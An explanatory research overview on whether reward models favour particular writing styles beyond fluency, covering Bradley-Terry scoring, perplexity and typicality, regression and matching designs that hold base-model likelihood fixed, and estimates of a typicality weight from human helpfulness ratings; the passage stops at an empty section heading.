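# Do reward models prefer stylistic features beyond fluency?

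## What reward models, fluency and style mean in this question

A reward model is a language model retrained to read a prompt and an answer and return one number that scores the answer's quality. Developers use these scores mainly in preference training, where a chatbot learns to write the kind of answers people choose. The training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. The scores depend on more than content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features on which reward models may rely too heavily: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

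Some of these preferences may be for predictable text rather than for style itself. Conventional, polished writing is often easier for language models to predict than other prose. A reward model starts as a language model and learns from the choices of people who may also like familiar wording, so it may score a style highly because the text is predictable. Researchers can test this by comparing answers in different styles that a language model predicts equally well and checking whether one style still scores higher.

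### From preference pairs to a score

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or please raters is called a base model. To make a reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer to its final hidden state, the list of numbers with which the network represents the text it has processed. In the usual design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, this layer takes the hidden state at the last token and outputs a single score for the whole answer. Developers can start from a base model or from one already trained to follow instructions. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, started from the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

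The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a mark for the answer that a rater chose. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to scores. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of choosing A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that reward models use:

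P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater would choose A 82 percent of the time. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B, in which case the update lowers A's score relative to B's.

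Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these figures. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, and a "preference" for a style is always a difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The penalty also doesn't reflect why the rater chose an answer. If the chosen answers contain more bullet points, the model can reduce its penalty by giving higher scores for bullet points or for anything else that tends to accompany them.

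Research on this subject also covers LLM judges, which are language models prompted to compare or grade answers. An LLM judge usually has no scoring layer and no Bradley-Terry training, so findings about judges may not hold for reward models. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answers.

### Log-likelihood and perplexity

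A language model assigns each token in a text a probability in light of the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of the text is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, and dividing by the number of tokens T gives an average per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens))

Low perplexity means predictable text. When the text is an answer, the prompt usually counts among the earlier tokens.

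If a model treats each word in "Dogs like long walks" as one token and gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, the product of the probabilities is 0.01. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of 0.01, or −4.61, the average per token is −1.15, and the perplexity is e^1.15, about 3.16. This means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally probable tokens at each step. Replacing "walks" with "sonatas", which has a probability of 0.0008, raises the perplexity to 17.8, because one unexpected word can change the average a lot in a short text.

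A longer text can have a lower total log-likelihood but a better average per token. If the original sentence continues with "too", at a probability of 0.5, the total log-likelihood falls from −4.61 to −5.30, because every extra token makes the exact string less probable, but the perplexity improves from 3.16 to 2.89. Two answers with the same perplexity can therefore have very different total log-likelihoods if one is much longer, so researchers have to decide which quantity to hold equal.

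Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it. Two answers may be equally predictable to a small, old model but not to the model that a reward model was fine-tuned from. A comparison at "equal perplexity" therefore becomes less reliable the more these two models differ.

### Fluency, typicality and style

Suppose a user asks how to avoid losing the photos on a laptop. Three answers might give the same advice:

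- clumsy: "You should the photos copying somewhere other, because of drive it fails."
- plain: "Copy your photos to a second drive, because drives fail."
- plain with a flourish: "Copy your photos to a second drive rather than trusting to luck, because drives fail."

Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text is. Of the three answers, only the clumsy one lacks it. The grading instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) separate fluency from style. Under them, being too casual or not polished enough is not a fluency defect, and well-formed lists and headings are formatting choices. By that standard, the plain answer and the one with the flourish are equally fluent.

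The two answers differ in a style feature, a property of an answer's wording or layout that can change while the content stays nearly the same. The "rather than" clause is a real example, which *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tests on four reward models. The content is only nearly the same because the clause adds a faint reproach. The clause also makes the answer longer, so the paper includes a comparison with a non-contrastive clause of equal length.

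Typicality is how probable a text is under a base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measure it by log-likelihood, reasoning that a model trained on a very large body of text has learned what text is usually like. The clumsy answer would almost certainly be less typical than the plain one. The effect of the flourish is harder to guess. "Rather than" is a stock construction and might make the words after it easy to predict, whereas an original metaphor in its place would probably make the answer less typical.

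Style and typicality often change together. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite personal narratives and used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure perplexity. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for those by Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a reward model scored the GPT-5.4 rewrites higher, it could be responding to their style or to their predictability, and a researcher could not determine which from the scores alone.

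Perplexity is a much less reliable measure of fluency, although researchers often use it as one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) treats the perplexity of an answer as an estimate of its fluency, while *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) calls it a weak proxy. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They steered language models towards chosen topics by several methods and had an LLM judge rate the fluency of the output. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between average fluency and average perplexity was 0.

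Their examples show why this happens. A string that repeats "carrots are carrot" has a perplexity of 4.29, lower than the 5.15 of a plain, well-formed passage about carrots as a source of vitamins. An ornate sentence about a young rabbit dreaming of the sun has a perplexity of 17.47, and the grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" has one of 50.31. Many of the texts came from models that steering had pushed into repetition. This fault is less common in the chatbot answers that reward models usually score, so the correlation there may well be better than zero. Still, perplexity can overrate dull repetition and underrate fluent but inventive prose.

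A text's perplexity also depends on its content. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, model the probability of a sentence as depending on how probable its message is and whether the sentence expresses that message grammatically. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. If two answers say different things, a difference in perplexity may therefore reflect only their subject matter, not the quality of the writing. For this reason, Hu and colleagues recommend using minimal pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ in one respect and convey nearly the same message.

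A study that holds base-model perplexity fixed therefore controls for typicality, but only roughly for fluency. To rule out fluency too, a researcher needs to check that both answers read naturally.

### Rival explanations of a style preference

If a reward model scores answers with a flourish above plain ones across many similar pairs, there are three main explanations.

- The typicality explanation: the reward model favours text that a base model finds probable, and the style comes along with it.
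- The style explanation: the reward model credits the style feature itself.
- The quality explanation: the styled answers are clearer, more correct or otherwise more useful, and the reward model credits that.

Reward models could score typical text higher because raters prefer it. Zhang and colleagues point to findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. The preference could also come from the pretrained model on which a reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma models. When prompts asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, or something similar, the Llama group ranked words such as "success" relatively high, while the Gemma group ranked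 words such as "love" relatively high. The log-probabilities of pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same split. This shows that the probabilities learned in pretraining can affect reward scores, but the study examined values and single words, so it does not establish that a preference for a writing style arises in this way.

The style explanation requires only that the preference pairs favor one style. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a collection that developers had used to train several reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style structure, raters had chosen that answer 65.5 percent of the time. A model can lower its training penalty by learning to credit lists, and may then keep crediting them where they don't help. But the same figure is consistent with the quality explanation, since raters may have chosen the lists because they were easier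 to read. A reward model is crediting style if it raises the score of an answer that the list has not improved, even if it learned to do so because lists usually accompany good answers.

Zhang and colleagues write the typicality explanation as an equation, in which the score is the sum of an answer's true usefulness, its log-likelihood under the base model multiplied by a weight α, and a noise term. Their equation has no term for style. Adding one, with a weight γ, puts all three explanations into a single line for the difference between two answers (noise aside):

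difference in score = difference in usefulness + α × difference in log-likelihood + γ × difference in style

When two answers have equal perplexity and are about equally long, the middle term is zero. If typicality alone explained the preference for styled answers, the reward model would then show no systematic preference for the styled one. The style explanation predicts that the preference remains, even between answers that careful readers find equally good. The quality explanation also predicts that it remains, but only where the style has made the answer better. Comparing answers of equal perplexity can therefore count against the typicality explanation, but deciding between the other two requires human judgements of the same pairs, or edits so small that they can hardly have changed the answer's usefulness. All three terms may be above zero at once, so the practical question is how large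 each is.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) applies this reasoning to a different feature, the language of an answer, and to an LLM judge. The judge's preferences correlated only modestly with the difference in log perplexity, at around −0.3 to −0.4. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was still more likely to pick an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English, so something other than predictability was affecting the choice.

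The typicality explanation fits some style features less well because they probably make text less predictable. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". If a base model assigns the second version a lower probability but a reward model scores it higher, a preference for typical text cannot be the reason, since it would lower the score.

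The answer determines whether correcting for likelihood would rid a chatbot of an unwanted style. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plain answer about the photos scores 1.0 and the one with the flourish scores 1.6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.6 means a predicted 65 percent preference for the flourish. If the average log-likelihood per token is −3.0 for the plain answer and −2.6 for the other, and α is 0.5, typicality accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the gap. Subtracting that amount leaves a gap of 0.4, or a 60 percent preference, so preference training will still encourage the flourish, though a KL penalty, which discourages departures from the model's starting behaviour, restrains it. If the remaining 0.4 reflects a real gain in clarity, removing it too will make the chatbot's answers worse. If α were 1.5 instead, correcting for typicality would close the whole gap.

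## How tests hold base-model perplexity fixed

The corrections at the end of the last section used invented values of α, the amount of reward that goes with each unit of log-likelihood. To test a real reward model, researchers have to either estimate α from scored answers or choose answers for which α makes no difference. Both approaches need answers in which style and likelihood vary separately.

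In *Voice Under Revision*, AI rewrites of 300 personal narratives had lower perplexity than the originals and differed from them in style. When the prompt was to improve the text but keep its meaning, the rewrites had on average 31 percent fewer contractions and 67 percent more commas, and the share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. The content changed much less. The rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 against their originals on a measure of shared meaning, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts.

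Larger changes in style didn't always bring larger drops in perplexity, though. Across 13 style markers, GPT-5.4 changed the narratives least, by an average of 0.60 standard deviations compared with 1.45 for Gemini, yet it lowered perplexity the most. A text can therefore take on much AI style with little gain in predictability. An analysis could not separate style from likelihood if the two always changed together.

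### Regression with likelihood and length as covariates

For a regression, a researcher collects many pairs of answers to the same prompts and has the reward model score every answer. A base model supplies the log-likelihoods. The researcher then fits this equation to the pairs:

reward difference = a + γ × style difference + α × log-likelihood difference + λ × length difference + error

Every difference is the first answer minus the second. The style difference is 1 if only the first answer has the feature, −1 if only the second has it, and 0 otherwise. Log-likelihood is usually averaged per token, and length is often the log of the token count. The constant a should be close to zero if the order within each pair is random. The coefficient γ is then the expected reward gap between a styled and a plain answer that are equally likely and equally long.

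To see how much the control has removed, the researcher fits the equation a second time without the log-likelihood term and compares the two values of γ:

share surviving = adjusted style coefficient / raw style coefficient

The share is the adjusted style coefficient, from the regression with log-likelihood, divided by the raw one, from the regression without it. Both regressions should include length, because otherwise the ratio would mix the effect of likelihood with that of length. A share of 1 means that likelihood explains none of the style preference, and a share of 0 means that it explains all of it. The units of reward cancel out, so researchers can compare the share across reward models that score on different scales. The share is unstable when the raw coefficient is close to zero, because a trivial difference between the coefficients can then become a large percentage.

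In an invented example, all answers are equally long, and styled answers average 0.50 higher in score and 0.20 nats per token higher in log-likelihood than plain ones. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm; a gain of 0.20 nats per token lowers perplexity by about 18 percent.) Among answers of the same style, those that are one nat per token more likely score 1.5 higher, so the fitted slope α is 1.5. Likelihood accounts for 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.30 of the score gap. The remaining 0.20 is the adjusted coefficient, and the share surviving is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40 percent. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the adjustment lowers the predicted preference for the styled answer from 62 percent to 55 percent.

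The slope in this example comes from comparisons within each style. The regression can estimate α only if predictability varies among the plain answers and among the styled ones. If a dataset has only one plain and one styled answer per prompt, this variation comes only from differences between prompts, so a better test has several answers in each style per prompt.

*Fairness or Fluency?* uses a regression of this kind to study the effect of an answer's language. The outcome is an LLM judge's preference, measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of picking answer 1 and answer 2. One regression includes only the difference in log perplexity, and a second adds an indicator for each pair of languages. The study reports the incremental R², the additional share of the variation in preferences that the language terms explain, and uses an F-test to check whether this addition is larger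 than chance would produce.

Incremental R² and the share surviving can give quite different impressions. If only a few pairs in a dataset differ in a style feature, the feature can matter a great deal in those pairs but explain little of the total variation. Incremental R² also attributes to likelihood all the variation that likelihood and style could both explain, because likelihood enters the regression first. The coefficient more directly measures how much of an average style preference is left after controlling for likelihood.

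The regression assumes that reward rises linearly with log-likelihood, which may be wrong. A reward model could penalise very improbable text heavily but give nearly the same reward to all reasonably probable text. If styled and plain answers are both reasonably probable, a straight line fitted to the whole range would attribute too much of the reward difference between them to log-likelihood. A researcher can check by plotting reward against log-likelihood within each style, or by fitting a curve.

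### Matching answers on perplexity

Matching does not assume a linear relationship between reward and perplexity. The researcher generates, say, 20 plain and 20 styled answers to each prompt, pairs each styled answer with a plain one of nearly identical perplexity and length, and discards answers without a close match. The average reward difference across the remaining pairs is the adjusted style preference. Dividing it by the average difference before matching gives the share of the preference that remains after matching. Both averages should come from the same prompts so that they are comparable.

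The answers that remain after matching on perplexity may be unusual. If a style generally makes text more predictable, the styled answers that can be matched will tend to be the least predictable styled ones, and the plain answers the most predictable plain ones. For example, a styled answer could be hard to predict because it contains an obscure fact, while the plain answer matched to it repeats a commonplace. The reward model may then prefer the styled answer for its content. Matching on perplexity alone can thus introduce a difference in usefulness that the original answers didn't have, so researchers also need to compare the quality of the matched answers.

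Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) matched answers directly on quality in *Not X, but When*. They took chatbot answers containing the Mandarin construction for "not X, but Y" and made versions with the order reversed, as in "Y, not X". A language model graded the general quality of both versions, and the researchers kept only the pairs with identical grades on every applicable aspect except the clarity of the construction itself. Three of their five reward models still preferred the original order. This is evidence against the quality explanation, to the extent that the grades can reflect small differences. But the typicality explanation remains open, because one word order may be more common and the study did not match on likelihood. Keeping only pairs with nearly equal perplexity would test that explanation.

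A steeper slope requires a closer match. With a slope of 1.5 per nat, a leftover mismatch of 0.02 nats per token adds 0.03 to the reward difference. That is small compared with the 0.50 in the invented example, but it would matter for a style preference of 0.05. A stricter tolerance discards more pairs, which makes the estimate less precise. A researcher can also match loosely and then run the regression on the matched pairs to adjust for the remaining mismatch.

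### Subtracting the likelihood that several models share

A text can be probable under a given model because it is conventional prose that any language model would predict, or because it resembles that model's own way of writing. Scoring the text under several models separates these two sources:

relative log-likelihood = log-likelihood under one model − average log-likelihood under the others

Suppose an answer has an average log-likelihood of −0.60 nats per byte under model M and a mean of −0.70 across a group of other models. Its relative log-likelihood is +0.10, which suggests that its style somewhat resembles M's. A stock phrase that every model predicts equally well has a relative log-likelihood of about zero, however probable it is. The researcher then checks whether rewards rise or fall with relative log-likelihood. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses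 this test, but with the median of the other models instead of the mean, so that one outlier has little influence.

This design needs no list of style features, which is useful when nobody knows what makes a model's writing recognisable. However, it can't estimate the effect of lists, metaphors or any other named feature, or the share of that effect that remains when perplexity is held fixed. A positive result would mean that the reward model favours text resembling one model's output more than general predictability explains, but it wouldn't show which traits of that text earn the reward.

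The subtraction can also remove some of the style under study. If all the models have learned the same chatbot habits, those habits raise the log-likelihood under every model and are subtracted along with ordinary predictability. The test would then miss a reward for the shared AI style and detect only a reward for differences between the models' styles.

Subtracting the average log-likelihood across models can also remove too little of the effect of general predictability. It works fully only if a change in predictability affects all the models equally. A small model may be nearly as good as the others on ordinary prose but much worse on rare words. Its relative log-likelihood would then be higher for ordinary prose, so a reward model that prefers typical text could appear to prefer the small model's style. Including both the average and the relative log-likelihood in a regression would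 guard against this.

### Minimal pairs with a measured change in perplexity

In a minimal-pair test, the reward model and the base model each score two versions of the same answer. An edit that barely changes the content may still make the text more or less predictable, so the analysis has to account for the change in log-likelihood.

One option is to keep only the edits that leave log-likelihood almost unchanged. Another is to use all the edits and fit a line to the change in reward against the change in log-likelihood. The line's height where log-likelihood does not change is the style preference at equal likelihood. Suppose adding a metaphor raises the reward by 0.10 on average when it makes the answer 0.10 nats per token less likely, and by 0.40 when it makes the answer 0.10 nats per token more likely. The line passes through 0.25 at zero, so the reward model would add 0.25 for a metaphor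 that did not change the answer's likelihood.

Edits that lower a response's likelihood under the base model but raise its reward are especially informative, because a preference for typical text would lower the reward. The style preference must be at least as large as the observed increase, unless the edit also improved the answer.

Several experiments compare edited versions of a text without measuring their perplexity. For example, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* describes controls for length and sentiment in its "rather than" pairs, but none for perplexity. Adding one would only require scoring each version once with a base model.

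Average log-likelihood per token is a weak measure of a small edit in a long answer. Suppose an answer of 200 tokens has an average log-likelihood of −2.00, for a total of −400. Replacing an ordinary word with a rare one whose log-likelihood is 6 nats lower changes the average only to −2.03. The rare word may change the reward model's score substantially, even though the average makes the edit look almost neutral in likelihood. Also reporting the change in the total, or the log-likelihood of the edited sentence alone, shows how much the edit changed the likelihood.

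Whoever writes the edits can also introduce a confound. A language model told to add a metaphor may also smooth the rest of the sentence, which may raise both the sentence's likelihood and its reward. Fixed rules, such as deleting a clause or removing bold type, avoid this problem but work only for some features.

### Choices in measuring likelihood

All four designs depend on which base model supplies the likelihoods, and the right choice depends on where a preference for typical text would come from. If reward models inherit it from pretraining, the likelihoods should come from the pretrained model that the reward model was trained from. For the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade*, that would be the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. If the preference comes instead from raters who like familiar wording, the best measure is a model trained on text similar to what those raters have read, which may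 be a different and perhaps older model. A test that gives similar results with both models is more convincing than a test with either alone.

Studies have used different models to measure perplexity, depending on their purpose. *Fairness or Fluency?* uses the judge's own perplexity because it tests whether the judge favours text that is familiar to it. Macocco and colleagues used a separate model, OLMo2-13B, because the steering methods they studied alter a model's own probabilities in unknown ways. An instruction-tuned model is a poor substitute for a base model here because preference training has already made it more likely to write in the style that raters reward. Its likelihoods therefore partly reflect the preference that the test is meant to isolate.

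Researchers must also choose whether to condition likelihood on the prompt. Without the prompt, a correct answer about a rare disease looks improbable because the disease seldom comes up. Conditioning on the prompt makes the disease's name easy to predict, which removes much of the topic's influence and makes likelihood depend more on wording. But likelihood then also partly measures relevance, because an answer that ignores the question is improbable given the prompt. A reward model should score such an answer lower for its irrelevance, and the regression would attribute some of that penalty to low likelihood and overestimate α. Comparing only answers that address the question reduces this problem.

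The prompt's format also affects perplexity, because a base model has not been trained specifically to answer questions. When an answer directly follows a question, the model may score the text as if it came from the middle of an exam paper or a web forum. Researchers have to choose one layout, such as the labels "Question" and "Answer", and use it throughout.

*Fairness or Fluency?* went further, because an answer can have a high perplexity just for being phrased differently from the judge's own replies. The judge first answered each question freely. GPT-4.1 then fitted the test answer into the phrasing of that reply, and the researchers computed perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. For a question about the moral status of an action, the judge's own closing words, "regardless of its consequences", stayed in the text but did not count towards the perplexity. This makes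 sense for a study of language, where phrasing is a nuisance, but it would erase the feature under test in a study of style. Restricting perplexity to the answer's own tokens is still worth borrowing, since the prompt's tokens are the same for both answers and would only dilute the difference.

Researchers also have to choose a unit for the average. Models split text into tokens differently, so their per-token averages are not comparable. Suppose a 100-byte text has a total log-likelihood of −60 under two models, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 24. The averages per token are −3.0 and −2.5, while the average per byte is −0.60 for both. Fein and colleagues normalise by bytes for this reason. A comparison within one model can use either unit, but the choice affects how likely some styles appear. In the standard encoding, a plain letter takes one byte, a long dash three and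 most emoji four, so dividing by bytes spreads the low log-likelihood of an unexpected emoji over more units.

Finally, the regression needs a separate term for length even when it uses average log-likelihood per token. Reward models often respond to length directly, and later tokens tend to be easier to predict because more text precedes them. Using total log-likelihood would not solve the problem, since the regression could hardly separate the total from length.

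*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) shows how much such additions can change an estimate. It analyses votes from compar:IA, a French service where people compare answers from two chatbots. When the analysis included only formatting features, bold type was associated with a 20.4 percent advantage. Adding length and linguistic features reduced the estimate to 11.0 percent, about 54 percent of its original size. These are human votes and the analysis has no perplexity term, so the result provides no evidence about typicality, but the calculation is the same for a reward model.

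The estimates also depended on controlling for which chatbot wrote each answer. When *What Wins a Vote?* left out this control, the estimate for bold rose from 11.0 to 29.1 percent, and the estimate for sentence length rose from 2.3 to 23.7 percent. Better chatbots may simply use more bold type and longer sentences. A study of reward models that pools answers from many chatbots runs the same risk and should either compare answers from the same chatbot or include a term for each chatbot.

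Length is harder to classify when the style itself consists of extra words, as a flourish does. A regression that holds length fixed then compares the styled answer with a plain one that has other words in place of the flourish, and the result depends on whether those words add information or just fill space. With minimal pairs, the researcher can choose the replacement words and report them.

### When the control removes too little

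The regression can remove all of the effect of likelihood only if the reward model responds to the same log-likelihood that was measured, which is rarely the case. The base model may be the wrong one, the prompt layout may be unnatural, and a single rare word can shift the average log-likelihood of a short answer.

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than error. Suppose that in the invented example the log-likelihood measure has a reliability of 0.6 among answers of the same style, and that the errors are random. These errors shrink the fitted slope to 0.6 times the true slope. Since the fitted slope was 1.5, the true one is 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5 per nat. The errors cancel out in the averages of the two styles, so the gap of 0.20 nats per token is still correct. Likelihood therefore explains 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.50, which is the whole reward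 gap, and the 40 percent that seemed to remain came entirely from measurement error.

With a reliability of 0.8, the true slope would be 1.875. Likelihood would explain 0.375 of the gap, leaving 25 percent of it unexplained. It is useful to report the reliability at which the leftover preference vanishes, which is the part explained before correcting for reliability divided by the raw gap, or 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. If the measure is clearly more reliable than that, some style preference remains under the model's other assumptions.

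Matching has the same weakness. Styled answers have a higher average log-likelihood, so when a styled and a plain answer have the same measured value, the styled answer's is more likely to be an underestimate and the plain answer's an overestimate. With a reliability of 0.6, the styled answers in such pairs are still on average 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 nats per token more likely than their partners. At the true slope of 2.5, this difference raises their reward by 0.20, the same false leftover that the regression produced.

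*Fairness or Fluency?* acknowledges that noise in its perplexity figures may have made perplexity explain less than it should and inflated the F statistic for language. A researcher can estimate the reliability of such figures by scoring the same answers with a second, similar base model and correlating the two sets of scores within each style. This works only if the two models' errors are independent. Models trained on much the same web text probably share some errors, which makes the estimate too high and the correction too small.

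Repetitive text weakens the control in a different way, because its perplexity can be very low even though it reads badly. A reward model would presumably score it low. If a dataset contains many such texts, some of the most probable answers will have the lowest rewards, and the fitted α will be too small or even negative. The regression will then subtract too little from the scores of ordinary answers.

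Since equal perplexity does not guarantee equal fluency, it makes sense to screen out repetitive answers or measure repetition separately. In the steering experiments by Macocco and colleagues, perplexity failed as a guide to fluency, but the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total) had a rank correlation of 0.81 with average fluency. A language model rated the fluency, and its ratings agreed substantially with human ratings on a sample of 1,200 texts. The ratio falls as texts get longer, so it is suitable only for answers of similar length, and it probably worked well largely because steered text is unusually repetitive. Varied vocabulary is also a style feature. In *What Wins a Vote?*, French voters favoured it by 16.8 percent with all the other measures included. Using the ratio to exclude obviously broken answers is therefore safer than adding it to every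 regression.

### When the control removes too much or enlarges the effect

Controlling for perplexity removes too much when the base model has already learned the style being tested. The web now contains a lot of text that chatbots wrote or edited, and a base model pretrained on it learns to assign their habits a higher probability. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* found that "rather than" was about seven times as common in a sample of 2026 research papers as in papers from 2019. A model trained on the newer papers would assign the phrase a higher probability, even if readers had not come to see it as better or more natural.

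In the invented example, suppose the gap of 0.20 nats per token comes from an older base model, and a recent one trained on more AI-written text gives a gap of 0.30. If the slope is 1.5 in both cases, the part of the reward gap that likelihood explains rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and the share left unexplained falls from 40 to 10 percent, even though the answers and their rewards are the same.

It is debatable whether this is a mistake. If developers built the reward model on that same recent base model, pretraining did make the AI style typical, and the reward model may score the style higher for that reason. But the regression would give the same result if training on preference pairs had led the reward model to reward the style directly, because the recent base model assigns higher likelihoods to text in that style. Separating the two possibilities requires text that is equally probable under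 the recent model but lacks the style. When style and likelihood are almost perfectly correlated, there is little such text, and the estimate of γ becomes very uncertain.

An older base model can partly check whether low perplexity comes from training on chatbot text. *Voice Under Revision* found that rewrites had lower perplexity under GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and cannot have learned the habits of today's chatbots. The rewrites must therefore have moved towards wording that was already predictable before chatbots became common. However, older models are less accurate, so controlling for their perplexity may remove too little of fluency's effect. Reporting the share of the style preference that remains with an old base model and with a recent one gives a range, but not strict bounds, because each model brings other errors.

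Leaving usefulness out of the regression can have a similar effect. Correct and relevant answers may be more probable under a base model than wrong ones, and reward models score them higher for being correct. The fitted α then includes some reward for correctness, which the regression subtracts from the estimated effect of any style that is more probable. Controlling for human quality ratings, or comparing answers that differ only in wording, reduces this error.

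Controlling for perplexity increases the estimated style preference when the style makes text less probable. If styled answers in the invented example were 0.20 nats per token less likely than plain ones and still scored 0.50 higher, the regression would add 0.30 instead of subtracting it. The adjusted preference would be 0.80, or 160 percent of the unadjusted one. Measurement error would again make the correction too small, so here the adjusted figure would understate the style preference.

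Stories by models that reason before answering can be less likely under a base model than stories by other models. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), stories by GPT-5, a reasoning model, had a perplexity of 16.3 under Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 9.5 for stories by the earlier GPT-4o. Stories by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a perplexity of 8.9, compared with 5.1 for its V3. In both cases the reasoning model's stories were about 0.55 nats per token less likely. If a reward model favoured typical text but still preferred these stories, its raw scores would understate how strongly it favoured their other qualities, which could include a better plot as well as style.

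Controlling for perplexity can therefore shrink or enlarge the measured preference, depending on the texts being compared. A researcher has to measure the likelihood gap for each style and each set of answers before assuming that the preference will shrink.

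## Evidence that typical text is itself rewarded

The most direct estimates of α, the weight on log-likelihood, come from human ratings. The evidence on reward models comes mainly from one-word answers, which leave little room for style but differ in how common they are.

### Estimates of α from human ratings

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. The researchers used correctness to stand for true usefulness and helpfulness to stand for the reward. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, so that the usefulness term in their equation cancels out. Two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base, supplied the average log-likelihood per token. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry regression to the pairs:

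log-odds that answer 1 has the higher helpfulness rating = α × (average log-likelihood of answer 1 − average log-likelihood of answer 2)

The estimate of α was 0.57 with the Llama likelihoods and 0.65 with the GLM likelihoods, each with a standard error of 0.07. If α were zero, estimates this large would almost never arise by chance (p < 10^−14).

An α of 0.57 means that an advantage of one nat per token multiplies the more typical answer's odds of getting the higher rating by e^0.57, or about 1.77, giving it a 64 percent chance. Most pairs differ by less than one nat, though. Zhang and colleagues report that the odds rise by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47 per standard deviation, depending on the base model. This implies that one standard deviation is about 0.6 nats per token. An answer that is more typical by that amount wins 59 or 60 percent of the time.

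Typicality alone seems too weak to explain raters' preference for lists. In *Voice Under Revision*, GPT-5.4's rewrites of personal narratives were about 0.25 nats per token more likely than the originals under GPT-2. With α between 0.57 and 0.65, that advantage gives the rewrite only a 54 percent chance of being preferred. In the sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time. If typicality were the only cause, a list would have to raise the average log-likelihood by 1.0 to 1.1 nats per token, cutting perplexity by about two thirds, which seems too much for formatting alone. The comparison is rough, because the prompts and raters differ, and noise in the likelihoods may have made the estimates of α too small.

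Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds ratios per standard deviation rose to 1.80 and 1.83 because the likelihood differences vary about twice as much across the full set. Pairs with unequal correctness probably include more garbled or off-topic answers, which a base model would also find improbable. A change in style usually shifts likelihood by much less, so the coefficient per nat is a better guide to its effect.

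### What else α may contain

Zhang and colleagues conclude that raters favour typical text independently of correctness. But two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness, length, tone and layout. If raters like a certain style and base models also find it probable, a regression without a style term attributes the appeal of the style to likelihood. Approximately:

estimated α = true α + γ × (average rise in the style difference per nat of log-likelihood difference)

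Suppose raters have no preference for typical text, so that the true α is zero, but a conversational tone raises an answer's log-odds by 0.6. Suppose also that the style difference (coded 1, 0 or −1, as before) rises by 0.5 on average for each nat by which the first answer is more likely. The regression would then give an α of about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, more than half of the smaller HelpSteer estimate. If raters mostly liked styles to which base models assign low probability, the true α would instead be larger than the estimate.

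Clarity and length can distort α in the same way. A clear explanation may be easier to predict than a muddled one, and it should also get a higher helpfulness rating. The regression has no term for length either. Longer answers often have a higher average log-likelihood, so raters who like fuller answers would raise the estimate.

Matching on correctness is also imperfect, because correctness ratings are human judgements. Two answers with the same rating may still differ in accuracy, and if the more accurate one is usually more probable, α will be too high. However, the psychological research that Zhang and colleagues cite suggests that people judge easily processed text to be more truthful. If so, the correctness ratings already include some of the bias towards typical text, and matching on them removes that part from α.

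Finally, the helpfulness scores came from people, not from a reward model. A reward model trained on such ratings might learn to score typical answers higher, but it might also learn the raters' real reasons instead, or exaggerate the link with typicality. Testing this would require replacing the human ratings in this regression with the reward model's scores.

### Other datasets and AI raters

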